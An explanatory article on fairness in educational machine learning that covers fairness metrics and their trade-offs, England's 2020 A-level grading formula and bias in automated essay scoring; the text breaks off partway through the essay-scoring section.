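# Fairness and bias in educational machine learning: grading, teacher evaluation and student outcome prediction

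## What these systems do and how bias in them is measured

Educational machine learning uses statistical models, fitted to records of past students or teachers, to make or inform decisions about present ones. Schools, universities and governments use these models mainly for four tasks. In grading, automated essay scoring marks written work in place of a human rater or alongside one. Some newer tools do this with a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can mark and comment on writing when given instructions. Value-added models rate teachers by attributing to them the gap between their students' actual and predicted test scores. Early warning systems, such as the one Wisconsin built to predict dropout, score students by their risk of failing or leaving so that staff can step in. In admissions, models rank applicants by their predicted performance. Software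 that flags suspected cheating and funding formulas that count students at predicted risk work in much the same way.

Concerns about fairness in educational assessment predate these tools. In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review of the research, Baker and Hawn note that scholars documented bias in educational testing from the 1960s onwards. By the mid-1970s, these scholars had several formal definitions of fairness, but found that the definitions often conflicted and struggled to find a principled way to choose between them, much as researchers did again forty years later.

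### From past records to a decision

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) divides the work of a predictive system into measurement, model learning and action, and illustrates each step with a college admissions model.

Measurement produces a table with one row for each former student. The row holds the student's inputs, such as high-school grades, standardised test scores, the number of extracurricular activities and some linguistic features of the application essay. It also holds a label, the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as final grade point average (GPA) or on-time graduation. Someone has to choose the label, and the choice matters a lot because the label alone determines what the algorithm optimises for.

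In model learning, an algorithm searches the table for a rule that links inputs to labels. A college might use linear regression for a continuous label like GPA. For a yes-or-no label like on-time graduation, it might use a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The college then uses the rule to score new applicants. In the action step, an admissions officer may read the score alongside the file, read only the files of applicants who score above a cut-off, or in principle decide on the score alone.

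A dropout model takes a student's inputs X and returns a predicted risk f(X). The school sets a threshold t and flags the student if f(X) > t. The threshold is not part of the fitted model, and a school may well set it by how many counsellors it can pay, but it affects how much bias an auditor will find. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, by Bird, Castleman and Song, examined a model that predicts degree completion at community colleges. It found nearly four times as much racial bias when the at-risk group was the bottom tenth of predicted scores as when it was the bottom half.

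Counting errors against outcomes works better for some uses than others. A school can check a dropout prediction by seeing whether the student dropped out. In essay scoring, the label is a human mark, which may itself be unfair. A college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Nobody observes a teacher's true effect on learning, so value-added models have no outcome against which to count individual errors.

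### What counts as bias

Baker and Hawn use a narrow working definition of bias, limited to cases where "model performance is substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups" of learners. Baker, Hawn and Lee keep this definition in a later review for the OECD and explain why it matters to schools. If a dropout model is 20% worse at identifying at-risk students in a historically disadvantaged group, many students in that group who need help will not get it. If the model is instead 20% worse at ruling out students who are not at risk, many will get help they do not need, which at best wastes their time. According to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), comparing accuracy between subgroups is the most common approach to fairness in educational data mining, the field that studies patterns in student records.

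On a wider view, unequal results matter even when accuracy is equal. A model that is right equally often about two groups passes Baker and Hawn's test even if it puts 10% of one group and 30% of the other on academic probation. But the gap it predicts may have unjust causes. Kizilcec and Lee point out that demographic gaps in college GPA can reflect unequal access to learning resources, stereotype threat (the pressure of a negative stereotype about one's group) or bias among the people who grade. A model that accurately predicts GPA will reproduce the effects of these causes in its predictions. Similarly, under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even without proof of intent.

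*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) takes this objection further, arguing that work on group accuracy tends to assume that the innovation is generally beneficial and that its benefits only need to be shared fairly. This assumption can be wrong. For example, a system that steered struggling students out of demanding courses could be equally accurate for every group and still leave all of them worse off.

Much of this disagreement is about what student records show. Kizilcec and Lee borrow two labels for the opposing positions. The "what you see is what you get" view holds that grades and test scores reflect merit or potential reasonably well after allowing for noise and structural bias, so a difference in outcomes may reflect a difference in preparation. The "we're all equal" view holds that groups do not differ in underlying ability, so any recorded difference comes from something else, such as the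 quality of neighbourhood schools, and a fair system should not pass it on. Collecting more records of the same kind cannot settle the matter, because ability can be observed only through them. The neutral term "disparate outcome" means a difference between groups in what a system gives them or in how often it is wrong about them, whatever the cause.

Some definitions of fairness compare individuals. One requires that similar students receive similar predictions, and another requires that a student's prediction would be the same if the student had belonged to a different group. Both are appealing but hard to apply, because the first needs an agreed measure of similarity and the second needs a valid causal model. Removing race from the inputs does not guarantee that either definition is met, because other inputs can carry the same information and act as proxies for race.

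### False alarms, missed cases and calibration

A yes-or-no prediction about dropping out can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a student predicted to fail who would have succeeded. A missed case is a student who fails or drops out without having been flagged. The two error rates are:

False alarm rate = students wrongly predicted to fail ÷ all students who succeed

Missed-case rate = students who fail without a flag ÷ all students who fail

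A false alarm rate of 26% means that the system flagged 26% of the students who went on to succeed. This is easily misread as meaning that 26% of flags were mistaken.

Wrongly flagging students and missing those who are struggling cause different harms. Kizilcec and Lee note that instructors may lower their expectations of flagged students and treat them in ways that hurt their performance, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. If the missed-case rate were higher for women, a support programme based on the predictions would help struggling men more than struggling women.

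Technical papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but studies differ on which outcome they call positive. In a model of dropout, a false positive is usually a student wrongly predicted to drop out, while in a model of graduation it may be a student wrongly predicted to graduate. Two papers can therefore report a higher false positive rate for the same group and mean opposite things, an ambiguity that the phrase "wrongly predicted to fail" avoids.

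Calibration concerns what a score means. A model is calibrated if, among students given the same predicted risk, the same share has the outcome in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the condition for a score S and an outcome Y, where Y = 1 if the predicted event happens:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B), for every value of s

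If the model outputs only "flag" or "no flag", calibration means that flagged students drop out at the same rate in both groups, and so do unflagged students. If it outputs a score on a finer scale, the score can be calibrated at every value and students above a threshold can still drop out at different rates in the two groups, because one group's scores may be clustered just above the threshold while the other's are spread well above it.

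*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for calibration. Without it, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. If a score of 60 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a counsellor who knew this would have reason to discount the score for the second group.

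### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, a model flags some students as likely to drop out in two groups of 1,100. The base rate, the share of a group that drops out, is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The model is calibrated because 60% of flagged students and 5% of unflagged students in each group go on to drop out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,100 | 1,100 |
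| Students who drop out | 110 (10%) | 330 (30%) |
| Flagged students | 100 | 500 |
| Dropouts among the flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Dropouts among the unflagged | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| False alarm rate | 40 of 990 (4%) | 200 of 770 (26%) |
| Missed-case rate | 50 of 110 (45%) | 30 of 330 (9%) |

Flagged students are equally likely to drop out in both groups, but students who go on to graduate are more than six times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. The model also misses nearly half of the dropouts in group A and only one in eleven in group B. Which group is worse off depends on how the flags are used. If flagged students get a free tutor, group A is worse off because more of its dropouts go without help. If they are put on probation, 200 students in group B are penalized because of a mistaken prediction.

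If the model had the same false alarm and missed-case rates in group B as in group A, it would flag about 211 students in group B, of whom 180 would drop out. The model would then no longer be calibrated, because a flag would mean an 85% risk of dropping out in group B but a 60% risk in group A. Among unflagged students, the risk would be 17% in group B and 5% in group A.

No better arithmetic will get round this. Chouldechova derives an identity that ties the quantities together. With p for the base rate and V for the share of flagged students who really do drop out,

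false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − missed-case rate)

The false alarm rate is 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.545, or 4%, for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.909, or 26%, for group B. If V is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups can have one error rate in common but not both. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) finds that when one rate is equal, the whole difference appears in the other. In the example, if V stayed at 60% and group B had the same missed-case rate as group A, the false alarm rate would still be 16% for group B and 4% for group A.

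Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general version for risk scores of any kind. They show that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who will have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who will not have it. To see why, let p be a group's dropout rate, x the average predicted risk among its eventual graduates and y the average among its eventual dropouts. In a calibrated model the predicted risks add up to the actual number of dropouts, so (1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model gives every graduate a risk of zero and every dropout a risk of one. A model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions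 are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human judges, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

Models are still far from predicting a student's future perfectly. Kizilcec and Lee describe a competition, reported in 2020, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict life outcomes from years of detailed survey data. The best model explained only 20% of the variation in high-school GPA.

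The theorems came from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool, including Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both races. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova showed how they could be. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool whose scores mean the same risk for both groups must produce unequal error rates. Researchers have since found the same conflict in the automated scoring of English proficiency tests and in predictions of which university students are at risk.

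One respectable argument against comparing error rates is that differences in false alarm rates follow from differences in risk, so they are poor evidence that a model discriminates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) reports an exercise in which risk scores for black defendants were made steadily less accurate until the false alarm rates of the two races matched. The rates matched only when the scores were barely better than random, so the black defendants detained at that point were selected largely by chance rather than by risk. The argument seems right about what the gap proves, but it doesn't change the situation of the 200 students in group B. It also takes the base rates as given, when the records behind those rates may be part of the problem.

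A calibrated system can still treat a group badly. Kizilcec and Lee describe a system for a school where 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. It flags every man but only a handful of women, chosen so that 25% of them drop out too. Flagged men and flagged women are then equally likely to drop out, but nearly all the women at risk go without help. Kizilcec and Lee advise choosing a fairness criterion based on how the flags will be used. If flagged students get extra study support, a school should want accurate predictions and comparable errors across groups. If being flagged has bad consequences for the student, there is a stronger case for flagging equal shares of each group.

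### Where bias enters

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that "biased data", the usual explanation for disparate outcomes, is too vague to be useful. They give the example of two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that underrates female job candidates. Collecting more records of women doesn't help him, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings are biased in the same way. Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources of harm. For schools, these can be grouped by where bias enters: the data, the label, the model or the deployment.

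*Data* concerns who is in the records. Suppose a district trains a dropout model on its city high schools, where long absences nearly always mean trouble, and then uses it in farming villages, where many good students miss two weeks at harvest. The model will wrongly flag many of those students. A similar problem appeared in a 2014 study, described in both reviews, in which Ocumpaugh and colleagues built detectors of boredom and frustration from students' activity in learning software. The detectors generally worked best on the kind of community (urban, suburban or rural) that had supplied the training data. Even a large dataset may include too few students from a small group. Baker and Hawn cite a university with more than 14,000 students in its sample, only 44 of them indigenous, for whom the graduation models were very unstable.

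The *label* may measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose a school trains a model on past teacher nominations to find gifted children. If the teachers tended to overlook children who spoke another language at home, the model will too, and an audit that compares its predictions with the nominations will show high accuracy for everybody. This is why Baker and Hawn rank bias in labels as the most worrying form of measurement error. Better algorithms and fairness metrics cannot entirely fix it, and sometimes it is best to predict something else.

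Here, *model* means what the developers fit and what they leave out. Suppose a university fits one equation to all its undergraduates and finds that logging in to course pages after ten at night is associated with poor results. Part-time students with day jobs can study only then, but the equation has no term for part-time status, so it marks them all as risks. Developers can fit separate models for separate groups, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the scoring of English proficiency, Loukina and colleagues found that training a model for each country made the skews between groups larger. The choice of algorithm can also matter. Baker and Hawn describe a study of retention in an online college programme where two decision-tree methods differed noticeably in fairness.

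*Deployment* covers who acts on the score and how. A school might buy a risk model to offer tutoring, and a new head might then use the same list to decide who may take physics. A student wrongly flagged as at risk could then miss a course, where before they would only have spent an hour a week in tutoring. Perrotta's *Algorithmic bias and fairness in education* describes automation bias, in which people trust a system's output over their own judgement and stop noticing its mistakes. Kizilcec and Lee worry that an admissions officer might doubt a prediction only when it contradicts a stereotype. They add that decisions can affect later training data. If applicants are rejected because of a biased model, the next model has even less data to learn from.

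### Which groups researchers have studied

Most of the evidence concerns race and gender, and most of it comes from the United States. Baker and Hawn found ten studies there that tested an educational algorithm for racial bias and nine that tested for gender bias. Baker and colleagues later added six more on race and three more on gender. The models were typically less effective for Black and Hispanic students. The newer studies tended to find smaller effects, perhaps because earlier researchers had left small effects unpublished. Some of the gender studies found bias against women, and others found bias against men.

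Few studies examine bias by characteristics other than race, nationality and gender. Baker and colleagues counted 15 in the United States, three in Europe and two in the rest of the world. Two of these covered disability, one on speech impairment in a test of spoken English and one on self-declared disabilities in course prediction. Four covered native language. Five, all American, covered family income, and in four of them the models worked less well for poorer students. The review found no studies on religion, age, sexual orientation, transgender status or the children of migrant workers. Some of the gaps have begun to close since then. In 2025, for example, Lee and colleagues published an analysis of bias affecting students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

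Part of the explanation is that researchers seldom record the demographics of the students they study. *Who's Learning?*, a survey of five years of papers in educational data mining, found that only 15% used demographic information in their analyses. Privacy rules discourage collecting it, and a company that looks for bias in its own product risks bad publicity or a lawsuit.

The other obstacle is small group size. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups*, used simulations and real data to show that estimates of bias vary widely when a group is small, a problem most likely to affect students from historically marginalised communities. In a group with 20 eventual graduates, wrongly flagging one more of them raises the false alarm rate by five percentage points. Choi and colleagues advise researchers to report confidence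 intervals, use at least two metrics, and stop treating bias as something a model either has or lacks.

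## England's A-level grades of 2020

Students in England usually take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to choose among applicants. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to arrange for students to be graded without exams and to keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of earlier years.

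Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got in each subject, along with a rank order of the class. Exam boards put these through a statistical formula designed by Ofqual. In July, Ofqual assured schools in its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) that the method gave "the fairest and most accurate results possible". Students received the calculated grades on 13 August, and nearly two in five were lower than the teacher's grade. On 17 August, after a public outcry, Ofqual withdrew them and gave each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's grade.

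A week earlier, Scotland's exam authority had lowered many teachers' estimates, and ministers had restored them after protests. Helen MacNamara, a former deputy cabinet secretary, later told the UK's Covid inquiry that she "could not believe" England had repeated the problem, according to EdCentral, an education news site. The International Baccalaureate, whose diploma is taught in many countries, calculated its 2020 grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's record, and raised some of them in August after complaints.

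Ofqual used a formula, which journalists called an algorithm, that it had fixed in advance, whereas a machine-learning program would have searched past records for the rule that predicted best. Like a trained model, though, the formula used past students' records to decide present students' results, and it raises the same questions about proxies and error.

### How the formula worked

Using teachers' predicted grades alone would have raised results by more than in any previous year. The share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some schools also predicted more generously than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on their school. Ofqual judged from earlier research that teachers are better at ranking students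 than at predicting their grades, so it kept the rank orders and, for most classes, set the predicted grades aside.

Ofqual published the method on results day in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For each grade, the exam boards first worked out c, the share of a school's students who had got that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years.

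The boards then estimated how the 2020 class compared with earlier ones. They divided students nationally into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16, and tabulated how each band had done in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, against 0.5% in the fifth band. Applying the table to the school's past students gives p, the share who would have reached a given grade if the school had matched the national pattern. Applying it to the 2020 class gives q, the equivalent share for that class. If q is higher than p, the 2020 class is stronger than its predecessors.

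Some students had no GCSE results that the boards could find. The boards calculated the share of students they could match, both for 2020 and for the earlier years, and used the lower figure, r, to scale the adjustment. The predicted share of the class at a given grade or better was then

P = c + r × (q − p)

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past students got an A*. With q = 6.5%, p = 5.2% and r = 0.89, P was 6.7% + 0.89 × (6.5% − 5.2%), or 7.9%. In a class of 35, that is 2.8 students, which the boards rounded to three. The top three students in the teachers' rank order got an A*, the next five got an A, and so on.

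In the last step, the exam boards gave each student a notional mark based on rank, then moved the grade boundaries in each subject to bring national results into line with the national prediction. Students close to a boundary were the first to change grade.

A student's own work affected the result only through the teachers' ranking. The formula also did not adjust for whether a school was improving. In a leaflet for schools, Ofqual (2020) explained that few schools improve or decline steadily over three years, so predictions based on a trend would be too unreliable.

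### A strong student at a weak school

Suppose 60 students at a school took history over the previous three years. None got an A* and three got an A. The 2020 class has 20 students and is much like the earlier classes, except for Amina, whose GCSE results put her in the top national band. Her teachers rank her first and predict an A*. The boards find GCSE results for 18 of the 20 students, including Amina, and for a larger share of the earlier students, so r is 0.9.

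| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past students (p) | Expected of 2020 class (q) | Prediction (P) | Students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 24.0% | 27.9% | 23.5% | 5 |
| C | 50% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 10 |
| D | 80% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.9% | 16 |
| E | 95% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 19 |

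The formula predicts an A* for 1.8% of the class, which is about a third of one student. The exam boards round this to zero, so Amina gets an A. Her teachers' prediction does not affect her grade, and she has no exam in which to prove the formula wrong. Only a lower national A* boundary for the subject could raise her grade.

If students like Amina do as well at this school as they do nationally, three such schools would together produce about one A* in a normal year, but the formula would award none.

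The student at the bottom of the list, ranked twentieth, gets a U because 5% of past students were ungraded, even if the teachers expected a pass. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a study for Ofqual by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, found that 28% of the entries that teachers had graded E became a U.

### Small classes and private schools

With only a handful of students, past results are a poor guide to present ones, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of n, the number of students in 2020, and m, the number over the earlier years:

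H = 2 ÷ (1/n + 1/m)

If H was 5 or less, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the formula applied in full. For values in between, the boards mixed the two grade distributions, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H)/10. H depended on student numbers in earlier years as well as the current class size, though press reports usually described the rule as covering classes of up to five and up to fifteen students. For a school with eight students every year, n is 8 and m is 24, so H is 12 and the teachers' grades got a weight of 30%. A school with four students a year had an H of 6 and a weight of 90%. A school with no past results in the subject kept its teachers' grades.

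Ofqual expected that letting small classes keep their teachers' grades would push up results, since teachers' grades were generous. It could have lowered grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided that students there should not get lower grades because other schools had been optimistic. The effect varied greatly by subject. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough students to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools did, and the share was 0.2 points above the prediction.

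Private schools benefited because they tend to have smaller classes. They also enter more students for subjects with few takers, such as music and modern languages, as two statisticians pointed out in an analysis covered by Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020). Ofqual's figures for the share of grades at A or A* were:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, calculated grades | Rise in percentage points |
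|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 |
| Academy (state school outside local authority control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | 3.6 |

The private schools' lead depends partly on how the rise in top grades is measured. Because they started from a much higher level, their proportional rise was 11%, against 10% at comprehensives. The colleges did badly on either measure, with a proportional rise of under 2%. Channel 4 News' *FactCheck* noted that colleges also had the largest classes, so the formula applied to more of their students. According to TASO's *A level results and potential impact on disadvantaged students*, large sixth-form colleges have more students from poor families than private schools do. The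 small-class rule would produce this pattern, but the figures cannot separate its effect from ordinary changes in the strength of each year's students.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September that the regulator had known about the advantage to private schools and had been "unable to find a solution". He defended standardisation by saying it gave private schools less of an advantage than the teachers' grades would have. Tes (2020), which reported his statement, also obtained an email from results day in which Ofqual told the Department for Education that it lacked the capacity to analyse results school by school.

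The grades awarded after the withdrawal support Taylor's point. Schools Week's *Private schools got biggest top A-levels boost after grade U-turn* reported that 60.9% of private-school grades were A or A*, and that private schools still had the largest rise since 2019.

### What Ofqual's equality analyses found

As a public body with legal duties on equality and data protection, Ofqual had to consider how its method affected different groups. On results day it said there was no evidence of bias. Critics pointed to its own figures, in which standardisation had pushed a larger share of poorer students below a C.

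Lenon (2020), defending the system in *A-level Results 2020*, attributed the larger cuts to disadvantaged students' weaker GCSE results and to their schools' weaker records. The second reason is sounder, because the formula counted GCSE results only as a difference between the 2020 class and earlier classes at the same school. If a school's students always arrived with weak GCSEs, its past A-level results kept their grades down, and the GCSE results did not lower them further.

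Generous grading by teachers also contributed to the downgrades. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (2021), Stratton, Zanin and Noden found that teachers' grades had risen most at schools with low past results, where there was more room for them to rise. Standardisation could therefore lower grades more at those schools.

Ofqual published its fullest answer in December 2020. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in the exam results of 2018 and 2019. They looked at gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and social background, and found no systematic bias against any disadvantaged group. The calculated grades stayed closer to the earlier pattern than the teachers' grades did. But the formula was built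 to reproduce earlier results, so it was likely to do well in this comparison. The comparison also does not test whether the earlier gaps were themselves fair.

Noden and colleagues examined which students' calculated grades were lower than the grades their teachers had given them, using data on 246,110 students and 457,420 entries. The two grades were the same for 59% of entries, the calculated grade was lower for 39%, and it was higher for just over 2%. Most cuts were of a single grade, but for 10.3% of students, the calculated grades were three or more grades lower in total across all their subjects, for example one grade lower in each of three A-levels.

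These large cuts affected 11.6% of students from the most deprived fifth of areas and 9.8% from the least deprived fifth. They affected 13.1% of black students, compared with 10.0% of white students. Students with special educational needs were slightly less likely than others to be affected.

Noden and colleagues then looked at 82,830 students taking three A-levels, all in classes of more than 15. Personal characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in who received a large cut, while differences between schools explained over 30%. Before accounting for school, the odds of a large cut were 20% higher for black students than for white students. After accounting for school, they were 4% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that large cuts were related to the school a student attended, not to being black.

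This finding is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. The formula kept the teachers' rank order, so it could not single out black students within a class. It could disadvantage them only through the schools they attended, with school acting as a proxy for race, and comparing students within the same school removes that effect. The raw gap of three percentage points is therefore the better measure of the disparate outcome. The gap is modest, and it does not prove that the calculated grades were wrong, because the teachers' grades at those schools may have been too high.

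The study also has gaps where the controversy was greatest. Its detailed analysis leaves out small classes, and background data were missing for more than 40% of students at private schools and sixth-form colleges.

### Fair averages and unfair grades

A group's average can be right even when many of its members' grades are wrong. If ten of 100 students from poor families get one grade too low and ten get one grade too high, the average is still right, and the errors don't show up in a comparison of groups. Amina's lost A* is hidden in the same way if a middling student from a similar background gets a better grade than expected at a school with strong past results.

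When Ofqual tested the formula on GCSE English, schools' real results varied more between 2018 and 2019 than the formula's predictions did. Ofqual took this as a sign that standardisation would not widen gaps between groups. But it also meant that the formula would pull an unusually good class's grades back towards the school's past results. Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons education committee, complained that able students in failing schools were marked down for their school's history. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) reported that some schools' results were lower than in any of the previous three years.

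The best argument for the formula is that exams are imprecise too. Two competent examiners can give the same script different grades. Ofqual tried the formula on 2019 data and found that, in 51 of 55 subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. Its rate of exact matches was in roughly the same range as the rate at which ordinary markers agree with a senior examiner.

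This comparison is flawed because the test assumed that the schools' rank orders were correct, which nobody could check in 2020, and because one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. Also, an examiner's error can affect any student, who can then ask for a review of the marking, but the formula's errors fell predictably on students who were much better than their school's past results, and there was no script to review.

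A large school's past results are a reasonable guide to how many A grades to expect, but they give very little indication of whether a particular student would have earned one. The main fault therefore lay in using the formula to set individual students' grades from a forecast about their school.

Sir Jon Coles, the head of a large school trust, told the Covid inquiry in October 2025 that he had warned Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, that modelling could not be accurate and would cause "serious unfairness". Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson did not recall saying this, Tes reported, but he accepted that there had been too much "groupthink" about standardising grades. Boris Johnson, the prime minister in 2020, told the inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, according to the BBC.

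### Bias in the teachers' grades

After the formula was withdrawn, most students' grades were based only on their teachers' judgement. Stratton and colleagues found that these grades were about half a grade higher on average than in earlier years, but that gaps between groups of students had otherwise changed little. Girls closed a small gap with boys at A-level, and students at private schools and at schools in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others. Apart from earlier attainment, all the characteristics of students and schools together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

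Earlier research is mixed on which pupils teachers favour. A 2009 study by Burgess and Greaves compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds with their national test marks. Teachers gave lower grades to black pupils, pupils with special educational needs and those receiving free school meals. Predictions for university applications seem to show the opposite pattern. In a 2016 analysis by UCAS, the university admissions service, teachers were more likely to overpredict the grades of black and Asian applicants, women and people from deprived areas.

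Stratton and colleagues describe bias against students with special educational needs as the most consistent finding in this literature, though the effect is fairly small. They point out that a gap between a teacher's grade and an exam result does not show which is wrong. Exams partly measure skill at taking exams, while teachers may give credit for effort or attitude.

Any such bias would also have affected the calculated grades, since the formula used rank orders from the same teachers. The Education Policy Institute's *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) warned that if teachers tend to assess better-off students more favourably, disadvantaged students would be ranked lower. Ofqual had issued guidance to schools on avoiding unconscious bias, and its equality analyses found no sign of new bias, but they could only compare 2020 with earlier years. Nobody can say how far a particular teacher's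 prediction was from the grade a student would have earned, because none of these students sat the exam that summer.

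## Machine scoring of student essays

Automated essay scoring grades the writing itself, unlike Ofqual's formula, which used nothing the students had written. The program usually has no record of the writer's race, gender or first language. But spelling, grammar and choice of examples can reflect all three, so the writing can act as a proxy, much as school did in England.

### Three generations of scorer

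For the oldest kind of scorer, developers choose features of writing that a computer can count, such as grammar errors, sentence length and range of vocabulary. They then use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the marks human raters gave to a set of sample essays. With two features, the result might be

mark = b₀ + b₁ × (errors per 100 words) + b₂ × (range of vocabulary)

with b₁ negative and b₂ positive. The best-known system of this kind is e-rater, which ETS, a large American testing organisation, built in the 1990s for the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, call it the first system designed for high-stakes exams. ETS relies on e-rater alone only for practice tests and combines its marks with human ones in actual exams, according to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms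 Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*.

The second generation doesn't use the hand-picked features. Developers start with a language model, such as BERT or XLNet, that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on marked essays, often thousands of them, adjusting its internal weights until its output is close to the human marks. These models tend to be more accurate, but unlike the weights in a regression, theirs don't show what earns a mark.

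In the third generation, a teacher gives an LLM a scoring guide and an essay and asks for a mark. The teacher may include a few marked examples or none. This takes no technical skill. Jill Barshay reports in her FutureEd article that many teachers in recent webinars said they were already grading with ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools.

Researchers usually measure accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the squared differences between machine and human marks with those expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By this measure, scorers trained on human marks generally do better than LLMs that have only a scoring guide. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English language tests, found that purpose-built systems gave almost the same marks as human raters on average, while LLMs' marks differed from the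 raters' by 1.14 standard deviations.

### What the fairness checks can detect

Much of the American evidence comes from PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. Human raters scored each essay from 1 to 6, and for most essays the collection also records the writer's gender, race, family income, disability status and English-learner status.

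The simplest check is the standardised mean difference. For each group, it is

(average machine mark − average human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

A common guideline allows an overall difference of up to 0.15 between machine and human scores. If the difference is 0.02 for white students and −0.20 for Hispanic students, the machine gives lower scores than human raters do to Hispanic students but not to white students.

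A second check compares students whose essays got the same human mark. For example, among essays that human raters marked 4, the machine's average score should be the same for boys and girls. Researchers also calculate the share of variation in the machine's errors, from 0 to 1, that is associated with group membership.

All of these checks use the human mark as the label, so they cannot detect a bias that the raters share. If raters take half a point off essays with features of a regional dialect, a machine that learns to do the same will pass, while one that ignores dialect will fail because its scores for dialect speakers will seem too high.

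Human raters' marks differ by students' race. In the part of PERSUADE used for training in Badola, Zhang and Li's *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), the average mark was 3.20 for Asian students, 3.10 for white students, 2.80 for Hispanic students and 2.58 for Black students. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* cautions that such gaps may reflect inequities in American schooling as well as bias among raters, and the marks alone are not enough to separate the two.

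Matching essays on the human mark causes another problem, because human marks are noisy. Suppose essays from one group deserve a 4 on average, essays from another deserve a 3, and a quarter of the variation in marks within each group is luck. Essays marked 4 in the first group will deserve a 4 on average. Essays marked 4 in the second group will deserve only 3.75 on average, because a 4 is well above that group's average and some of the essays that got one were lucky. A perfectly accurate machine would therefore mark the second group a quarter of a point lower at equal human marks, and the check would wrongly show bias. This problem affects several of the studies below.

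### Early findings from trained scorers

A 2012 study of e-rater for ETS by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that it tended to give higher marks than human raters did to essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, FutureEd reports. The essays were written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. One possible explanation is that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters easily recognised as off topic but which had the countable features of good writing.

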